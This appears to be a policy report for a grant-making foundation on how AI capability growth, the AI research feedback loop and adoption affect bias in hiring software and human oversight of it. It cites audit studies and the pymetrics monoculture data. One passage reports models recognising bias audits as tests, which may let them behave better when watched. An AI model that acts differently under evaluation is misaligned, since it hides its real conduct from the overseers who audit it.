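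If computing power stopped growing altogether, Epoch's index would still gain about 7 points a year by a rough calculation, a little under half its recent pace. Across the models on the index, a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points. At that rate, computing power adds about 10 points a year if it grows 4.5-fold, and algorithms add 7 if they become three times as efficient. The total of 17 is slightly above the 14 or 15 points that Epoch has recorded. With a gain of only 7 points a year, METR's 80% time horizon would double every eight or nine months, by the rule of thumb that Naam reports.

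Even that is probably too optimistic. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Some of the best algorithmic improvements also help only in very large models. A shortage of chips or electricity would therefore slow both sources of growth, though only a severe shortage would stop progress within the foundation's three years.

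Data could restrict some abilities much more than others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace. In mathematics and programming, developers get round this by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Hiring has no such check, because an employer finds out only months later whether a recruit was a good choice and never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Software that judges applicants could therefore improve much more slowly than software that writes code.

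### The AI research feedback loop

AI that does AI research could accelerate the growth in AI capability as well as sustain it. In this AI research feedback loop, each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, think the loop could lead to an "intelligence explosion" that packs years of progress into months or less.

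They cite Anthropic's own figures. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, describes an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

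All of these figures measure how much AI the companies use for research, not how much faster the research goes. A programmer who accepts five times as much code may have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires three numbers that multiply to more than one:

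return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the return at 1. It uses Epoch's data to set the last number at 6.5. The middle number then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on Epoch's index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research output by about 15%.

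The threshold makes sense because discoveries get harder as algorithms improve. On these numbers, each time algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers need twice the effort to keep up the pace. Until now, companies have supplied that effort by hiring people and buying chips. The same doubling also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If each point increases research effort by 15%, the gains compound to roughly double the effort, so AI provides the needed increase. If each point increases it by 9%, effort rises by only about half, and progress slows unless companies make up the difference.

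Nine per cent is in fact the authors' estimate. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This puts the loop below the threshold, and the survey figure is probably too high. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced *AI 2027*, cites a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in coding, or about 4% per point. It also cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, or about 1% per point at most, though METR thought its method underestimated the speed-up. Engineers' time is only one part of research, so even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole.

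The return to research also makes the result less reassuring. The economist Parker Whitfill and his co-author Anson Ho have estimated this return for three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report their central values as 1.2 to 1.9. If those values apply here, the threshold falls from 15% to somewhere between 8% and 13%, and the 9% estimate is just above the lower end. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for experiments because the existing data are so weak.

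The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If engineers' productivity doubled over the first eleven points and doubled again over the last five, the average gain per point would still be 9%, but each of the last five points would have raised productivity by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

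Chan and colleagues also conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Their agreement is not fully independent, since Alan Chan commented on the other paper. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI fully automated AI research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other obstacle appeared.

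Each of those conditions could fail. Training a model can take three months or more, and a company cannot use the new model to build the next one until training finishes. Nobody knows how much computing power an automated workforce would need for its experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion.

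It is also uncertain what kind of research AI can do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples within its reach and then stops being useful. METR's test with the small language model is consistent with this, because volunteers had already found the easy improvements before the agents started. The remaining work was hard for people too, and The Decoder reports that the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, as Naam's estimates suggest, each extra benchmark point adds less to research than it seems to.

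The loop might also produce lopsided systems. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm faster, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise rejects the common inference that AI able to automate AI research will soon surpass people at everything. For B2, narrow progress could still do harm. Automatic checks let models improve quickly at programming, which also helps attackers break into computer systems.

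Recent capability growth does not show whether the loop is already operating. The faster progress that METR's researchers found inside Anthropic could come from the loop, from more computing power, or from both. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at similar evidence and judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The available numbers also indicate that AI is probably speeding up AI research, but probably not yet enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. Its contribution could become large enough within one grant period, and the companies hold most of the data that would show this.

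### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad argues against a stronger claim, the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only the assumptions about growth after that.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Even exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim of such fast growth deserves very little confidence without extraordinary evidence, and that showing that it is physically possible is nowhere near enough.

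Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but research on them became eighteen times less productive, and the industry had to make up for it with vastly more labour and capital. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

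Bottlenecks can also limit how much AI speeds up a process. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast.

Defenders of the explosion hypothesis have a good answer to the argument that ideas are getting harder to find. Chips improved for decades despite falling research productivity because the industry increased its research effort fast enough. In the AI loop, each success would add to the research effort by making the automated researchers better or cheaper to run. Whether these gains would outpace the growing difficulty depends on the same uncertain return to research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that if better software cannot sustain the loop, AI that improves chip designs or chip production still might. Those loops would be slower because factories take years to build.

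The bottleneck argument is correct, but progress could still become much faster. At ten times the present speed, a decade of progress would happen every year, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts this as dangerous even if growth never becomes faster than exponential. Regulators and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time they now expect.

Thorstad's objection about the burden of proof succeeds against anyone who treats an explosion as the default outcome. The evidence for one consists of a model with uncertain parameters and a few years of data, much of it from companies that benefit from being thought close to a breakthrough. *Interconnects' State of play of AI progress* similarly calls it very unlikely that AI will make progress 2 to 100 times faster within a few years. But the objection has less force against B2, which can be true without an explosion. At the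 recent pace, METR's horizon would grow a thousandfold in 40 months with no acceleration. Task length is not the same as intelligence, and the trend may not last that long, but a forecast of several more doublings is an ordinary claim.

### From capability to use

A2 depends on how many organisations use AI, which can change at a very different rate than AI capability. The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). It separates the invention of a new method from the development of products that use it and from the adoption of those products. Each stage moves at its own speed. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors for decades because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes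 are dangerous and organisations have to test a system before they rely on it.

The US figures fit this fairly well. On one question in a Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to data that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that percentage rate, adoption would double in about 28 months. Over the same 28 months, a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 128-fold.

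Unlike capability, adoption has a known ceiling of 100% of firms. A straight line through the two figures reaches 40% after another three years, and a logistic curve reaches 47%. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but either result would mean that more than half of American firms were still not using AI when the foundation's grants ended.

Adoption can also be shallow. The survey counts a firm whose staff draft a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that lets software reject applicants. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

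Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chatbots spread differently from electric motors. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Scott Alexander points out that many professionals started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions. A worker needs only a browser, and the firm may not know. Official figures on AI use could therefore be too low, and AI can influence decisions before anyone has set up a way to supervise it.

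A more serious problem for the slow view concerns B2. A company that develops AI can use a new model in its own research almost as soon as the model is ready. The research loop can therefore run at full speed while hospitals and town halls are still writing their procurement rules. Slow adoption would restrain the loop mainly through weak sales, which would eventually make investors less willing to pay for computing power. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most of the economy, their argument gives little reassurance about the laboratories.

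Capability and use grow at different rates because different people control them. A handful of companies can raise capability by buying more chips, and that work benefits every organisation that later uses the result. Adoption requires organisations to make thousands of separate decisions about contracts, staff training, legal liability and who answers for mistakes. A better model does not remove the need for most of these decisions.

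Once an employer has adopted a tool, however, a newer model can reach its users overnight. Many suppliers run their software on their own servers and can replace the model inside it without visiting customers. If fifty employers use such a program, all fifty may have a different system on Monday than on Friday, and an audit from the week before would describe a version they no longer use. The foundation should therefore ask each supplier how often it changes the model, as well as how many new customers it expects.

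## Work out what growth does to bias

The argument for repairing present faults relies on A3, the claim that bias carries over into new uses of AI and the harm multiplies. A simple estimate of the harm from one year of decisions has four factors:

total harm = people judged × gap in treatment × severity × duration

The people judged are the members of the disadvantaged group the system assesses that year. The gap is how much less often they succeed than equally qualified people from the favoured group. Severity is how badly a lost opportunity affects a person, and duration is how long the effect lasts. Being refused an interview for a summer job might matter for a few months, while being refused a mortgage can matter for decades.

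Only diffusion changes the number of people judged. A better model may lead more employers to buy screening software, but the number rises only when they do. Capability growth can narrow or widen the gap, because a more capable program may assess qualifications more accurately but may also detect subtler clues to a person's race or sex. It can raise severity if employers start letting software make final decisions instead of only a first sift. Duration depends mainly on rules and contracts, such as those that determine whether applicants can appeal and how soon they can reapply.

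### When use grows faster than the gap shrinks

Suppose screening programs evaluate 200,000 applicants from one group each year, and the group's pass rate is five percentage points lower than it should be. The group then loses 10,000 places a year in the next round of selection. The table shows what happens if better models halve the gap within two years.

| Situation | Applicants judged per year | Gap | Places lost per year |
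|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200,000 | 5 points | 10,000 |
| After two years, use quadruples | 800,000 | 2.5 points | 20,000 |
| After two years, use grows 35% a year | 364,500 | 2.5 points | about 9,100 |

If use quadruples, each applicant's risk halves but the group's losses double. Losses stay level if use grows by about 41% a year, because use then doubles in the two years the gap takes to halve. The 35% in the last row is the yearly growth implied by the Census Bureau's adoption figures, which cover all kinds of AI, so screening software could spread faster or more slowly. Because 35% is only slightly below 41%, losses could also rise if the gap closed more slowly. If it took three years to halve with use growing 35% a year, the yearly loss would by then be 12,300.

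The calculation leaves out the discrimination by recruiters that would have happened without the software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a field experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants with distinctively White names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. If a program with a five-point gap replaces recruiters with a four-point gap, it adds only 2,000 lost places to the 8,000 the recruiters would have caused. A program with a smaller gap than the recruiters' would reduce the harm as it spread, so A3 is not true of every system.

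The formula also gives the same result whether 10,000 people lose one place each or 1,000 people lose ten each, though someone who loses ten may be out of work for a year. Whether the same people lose places repeatedly depends partly on how many employers buy from the same supplier.

### One supplier and four million applications

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations use the same or similar algorithms, so their errors coincide. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for its effects in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The study therefore does not test today's models, and pymetrics' software did not use a chatbot or read résumés.

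Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The program gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average it recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position, and employers were likely to reject the rest without a person considering them.

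The company had published figures for all positions combined, which showed no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they combined the data. The software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply the rule job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

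| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate, all positions combined | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Number of those applications | 39,986 | 115,317 |
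| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last two rows imply an average gap of 29 percentage points for Black applicants at the affected positions and 25 for Asian applicants. In the combined data, the gaps with White applicants are only about six and five points. Combining positions hides much of the problem because jobs where a group does well offset jobs where it does badly. In Smith's interview with three of the authors (*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, 2026), Sarah Bana gave the example of a model that picks too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The foundation's auditors would make the same mistake if they calculated one ratio for all of a supplier's customers.

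The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Bana guesses that people's style of play acted as a proxy for race. One game uses balloons to measure risk tolerance, and she points out that someone at the poverty line may view risk very differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The employees used as training examples may also have been a fairly uniform group. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

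The same people were also rejected repeatedly. In 42 cases, positions at different companies used the same model, so someone who applied to them would get identical scores. More often the models differed but used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the decisions were independent, those shares would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more exact baseline from the positions' own rejection rates, and the observed share of people rejected everywhere exceeded it for every number of applications.

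Bommasani and colleagues applied the same test to the field experiment by Kline and colleagues and found no excess of repeated rejections. They suggest that the excess may therefore be specific to screening by a single supplier. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters deliberately made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, so any two competent recruiters would turn down some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not work out how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

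They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced results for 939 people. Everyone was recommended by at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job. In a simulation that limited applicants to positions similar applicants had chosen, they needed 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

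Missing data probably make the adverse-impact figures too low. More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis, and the authors left out positions where fewer than 30 people reported their race. Many applicants also lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force. The study is still the best available evidence of how one supplier's bias spreads across employers. That spread depends on who buys the software, and it could happen the same way with a much more capable model.

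### Bias in more capable models

Before chatbots became common, researchers disagreed about whether larger language models were more biased. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) describes two studies from 2022. One found that size explained little of the difference in fairness between models, and the other found that larger models did their tasks better but showed stronger gender stereotypes.

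In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied covert prejudice, which appears when nobody mentions race. They showed models texts in African American English and in Standard American English and asked what the writers were like. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models linked African American English to more negative traits. Using larger models or training on human feedback mostly did not reduce the prejudice and sometimes made it worse, notably in judgements about employability and criminality.

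Recent tests with names are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real US job adverts. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but different names. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Over 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 models from 2024 onwards either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

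A gap that changes direction still does harm. If a screening program favoured women by 5.80 points, 200,000 male applicants would lose 11,600 places. OpenAI's models seem to have become more neutral, with a racial gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023, 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024 and no significant gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues attribute this to changes in post-training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from text. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and GPT-3.5-turbo was their only model from before 2024. An employer's software may still have the old bias if it runs on a model of that age.

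Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put different names on otherwise identical applications and asked the models to rate, accept or rank the applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, their extra data ruled out a penalty for Black applicants larger than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. The lending and triage results were less precise.

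The order of the list mattered at least as much as race or gender. Candidates at the top gained about a tenth of a place. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found an order effect when four models compared 210 résumés in pairs, but little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with protected castes. Although an order effect could favour anyone, it could put a group with surnames late in the alphabet at a disadvantage if an employer lists applicants alphabetically.

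These audits might miss bias if the models behave better when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models applications that differed only in name, then asked what the request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so the researchers also ran a disguised version in which the applicants differed in quality as well as name. The models rarely described that version as a fairness test, and it showed no significant bias either, which makes the overall result more credible.

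However, a name is a weak clue, and tests with stronger clues still find bias. Kondapally and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate them for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English more negatively. The difference grew when the models rated both tweets side by side, as a program that ranks applicants might, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. All three models are well behind the current leaders, so the dialect result may be out of date, but the name tests on newer models do not refute it.

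*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested how the wording of job adverts affects the way six downloadable models score candidates. "Agentic" wording, which stresses qualities such as drive and independence, lowered scores for female candidates. Wording that hinted at exclusion lowered scores for non-White candidates by much more. Most of the effect came from labels that openly stated the candidate's group, which few real résumés do. Still, an employer could make a model that looks fair in a standard audit biased by rewording its job adverts.

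Studies that compare bias with model size or capability give no consistent answer. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured bias related to gender, race and religion on five tests. When models had to compare groups directly, larger models were significantly more biased in nine of the 15 combinations of test and characteristic, but in only one when models judged each group separately. Even in direct comparisons, a larger model was not always more biased. On one test, where models were told to choose at random, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still had a bias score of 58.8%, against 2.8% for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model.

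Paxton and colleagues used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of about 58,000 questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In a typical case, a man and a woman attend an engineering event and the model has to identify the engineer. The correct answer is "Unknown" unless the text says which of them it is. Google's Gemma 3 answered 39% of questions correctly at one billion parameters and 92% at 12 billion, but bias had no simple relationship with size.

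They also tested compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to run on cheaper hardware. Of 50 compressed versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the originals. But an auditor who recorded only biased answers would have missed that 20 of those 26 also answered "Unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. The apparent gain in fairness may therefore have come partly from avoiding questions.

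The result for capability is similar to that for size. *PowerBench* (2026), which studies how a requester's identity affects a model's willingness to help with requests that shift power, found no relationship between capability and bias by nationality across 24 models, or by language across 22. These decisions differ from hiring, and a sample of about two dozen models could miss a trend.

Developers' own reports add little evidence. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.8 generally as good as or better than Opus 4.7 across a set of safety tests that included bias, and found Claude Sonnet 5 similar to earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the bias test BBQ, and in the summary Anthropic describes the overall safety results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. These summaries group bias with topics such as harmful requests and users' wellbeing, so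 an employer could not use them to estimate how many applicants a model would wrongly reject.

The evidence supports a smaller gap for names in the best current models, probably because developers worked to reduce it. We can't assume from this that each gain in capability reduces every kind of bias. The foundation can include a halved gap in its calculations, but should also try an unchanged one. If use quadrupled and the five-point gap stayed the same, the group would lose 40,000 places a year.

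### Biased outputs as training data

A biased system can also pass its bias on to its successors. This happens most simply in hiring. If a program rejects too many people from one group, the staff will include few people from that group. When the supplier trains the next version to look for people like the current staff, as pymetrics did, the new program has fewer examples from that group. It also has no data on how the rejected applicants would have performed, so nothing in its data corrects the error. If reviewers follow the program's biased advice and the supplier uses their decisions as further examples, that can add to the bias.

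How far this goes depends on how much of the old gap survives each round. Suppose that a new version would have a gap of *b* points even with training data from a fair process, and that it also inherits a fraction *f* of its predecessor's gap:

new gap = *b* + *f* × old gap

If *b* is 2 points and *f* is 0.5, the gap settles at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 points. If *f* is 0.9, it settles at 20. It grows without limit only if *f* is 1 or more. So a feedback loop can make bias much worse without making it grow for ever. How much worse depends heavily on *f*, which none of the hiring studies above measured.

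Language models could also pick up bias from text that other models generated. According to Anthropic's system card, the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included such text. Web pages that people wrote with AI are another possible source. Bias can also enter through reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so determine which kinds it learns to give. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American English. A language model trained with such a reward model might learn to avoid the dialect or to rate its speakers lower.

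There is good evidence for these routes but not for the complete loop. Anthropic's disclosure shows only that new models learn from old ones' output. Developers filter their data and can train against known stereotypes. The newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured White names less than GPT-3.5-turbo did, which suggests that inherited bias does not always outweigh those efforts. The loop is more plausible for biases that nobody measures, such as those linked to dialect or to how people play a game, because developers have no reason to correct them. Researchers would have to follow one supplier's software through several versions and compare the gap before and after each retraining to show that the loop operates in hiring.

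### Whether better AI will make bias cheap to remove

An optimist could accept all of this and still object that the foundation should wait. If AI will be able to find and correct bias at almost no cost in a few years, the foundation has less reason to pay for audits now.

Testing software for bias is already much easier than testing people. Kline and colleagues spent a year and a half sending about 83,000 applications to employers. Gao and colleagues could put each of their 14 models through 48,048 decisions about race alone and repeat the test whenever a new model came out. Bommasani and colleagues could find out how the same person would fare with 495 models, which no experiment with human recruiters could do. AI can also search for bias that people have not thought of. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a system that writes questions for chatbots, scores the answers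 and keeps changing the questions to find subjects where bias is more likely.

But lack of data is a bigger obstacle than the cost of running tests. Hiring software often works out of public view, and researchers seldom get access without buying it. According to Bana, most suppliers keep their data "under lock and key", and she knows of no other independent team with access like hers. Even with that access, the researchers did not know the race of most applicants. Better AI cannot make a supplier open its records, and a program that guessed applicants' race from other information would add errors and privacy problems.

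A test that is easy to run can also measure the wrong thing. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its official example appears to combine data from different jobs and employers. Combining data this way made pymetrics' figures look acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them. Explanations generated by the software can't replace a count of its decisions, because Roy and colleagues found that models' explanations often did not match their decisions.

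Removing bias is harder than detecting it. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. This reduced bias for some traits when the models rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when they compared two. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that fairness depends on context, so both the company that provides a general-purpose model and the organisations that use it have duties. OpenAI or Anthropic can test a model on standard résumés, but only the employer and its supplier know which job adverts, qualifications and cut-off scores they use.

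They also need a reason to act, and lawsuits may provide one. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims to proceed against Workday, whose screening software many large companies use. The plaintiffs allege that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A costly judgment would probably do more to make suppliers look for bias than a cheaper testing tool would.

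The objection does give the foundation a reason to change what it pays for. The foundation should not spend much on having specialists write test résumés by hand, since AI can increasingly do that. The audit grant would achieve more by obtaining suppliers' records for each position and persuading employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first screening, as Bana recommends. If some of the people the software would have rejected do the job well, the employer will have evidence of the software's mistakes that tests with invented résumés cannot provide.

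## Work out what growth does to human oversight

A3 covers weak oversight as well as bias, and the foundation's second applicant proposes to train the staff who review the software's rejections. Better AI should make fewer mistakes, but it could also make those reviewers less able to find the mistakes that remain. The people being screened gain only if the first effect is larger.

### What a reviewer needs

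To catch a wrongful rejection, a reviewer needs time, information and the authority to overrule the software. They also need to know the job well enough to recognise a good candidate, and they need a motive to disagree, because agreeing is nearly always quicker. One missing condition can make the others useless. For example, an expert with full authority but only twenty seconds per file will approve almost all of the software's decisions.

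Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | What Article 14 requires | How growth can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reviewers can understand the system's abilities and limits | The model changes overnight, or AI takes over the work that kept reviewers in practice |
| Time | Nothing specific | AI produces more work for each reviewer |
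| Information | Reviewers can interpret the output correctly | Checking a more sophisticated answer takes more expertise |
| Authority | Reviewers can ignore or reverse the output and stop the system | An AI agent may act before anyone looks |
| Motive | Reviewers can stay aware of automation bias | Errors become rare, so checking seldom seems worthwhile |

A supplier could do much of what the rule requires by providing a good manual, a readable display and a stop button, but a reviewer with all three could still lack the time to decide whether to press the button. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

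It would be hard to prove that a hiring reviewer had failed to meet the standard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that nobody can say a reviewer relied too much on the software without knowing what the right decision was, and in hiring, people may disagree about that. A supplier might define fairness as equal selection rates, while an employer might define it as the same cut-off score for everyone, and the law is unclear about whose definition the reviewer should apply. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias in court.

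*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible checks ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but testing whether reviewers catch errors requires planting known errors in their files and counting how many they find. A conscientious reviewer with a light workload could probably do everything Article 14 describes, but the article sets no minimum share of errors reviewers must catch.

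### Reviewers with biased advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human review removes bias. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a profitable loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

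In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair AI and a third from the generic one. Participants earned more if the applicant they picked had done well. The researchers told everyone with AI advice which version they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

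Human review did not remove the bias. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed to favour men with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased choices against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals often didn't follow the AI's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Advice that people mostly ignore can still harm a group, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions. The professionals also overruled the AI to suit their own preferences, which influenced their choices as much with AI advice as without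 it.

The warning gave users of the generic AI the awareness that Article 14 calls for, but they had a reason to ignore it because most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, including the biased version. In interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had been right. The European Commission, whose research centre led the study, acknowledges in a summary by its EU Policy Lab (2025) that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

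Adding up numbers is not much like a job, and the professionals saw six facts about each applicant instead of a full file. How closely people follow biased advice also varies widely between experiments. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people chose a race-biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, though they had treated the groups equally without it. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which people kept reproducing an AI's biases when they later made judgements alone. An employer that switched off a biased program might still have biased reviewers.

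Reviewers also lack information about groups, because they see one file at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without recognising how poorly it performed. Someone reviewing the pymetrics recommendations would have had the same difficulty, since each rejection could look reasonable even at a position with a gap of 29 points. The second proposal therefore cannot replace the audit in the first.

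### Automation bias among experts

According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

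| Radiologists' experience | Usual share rated correctly | Share rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

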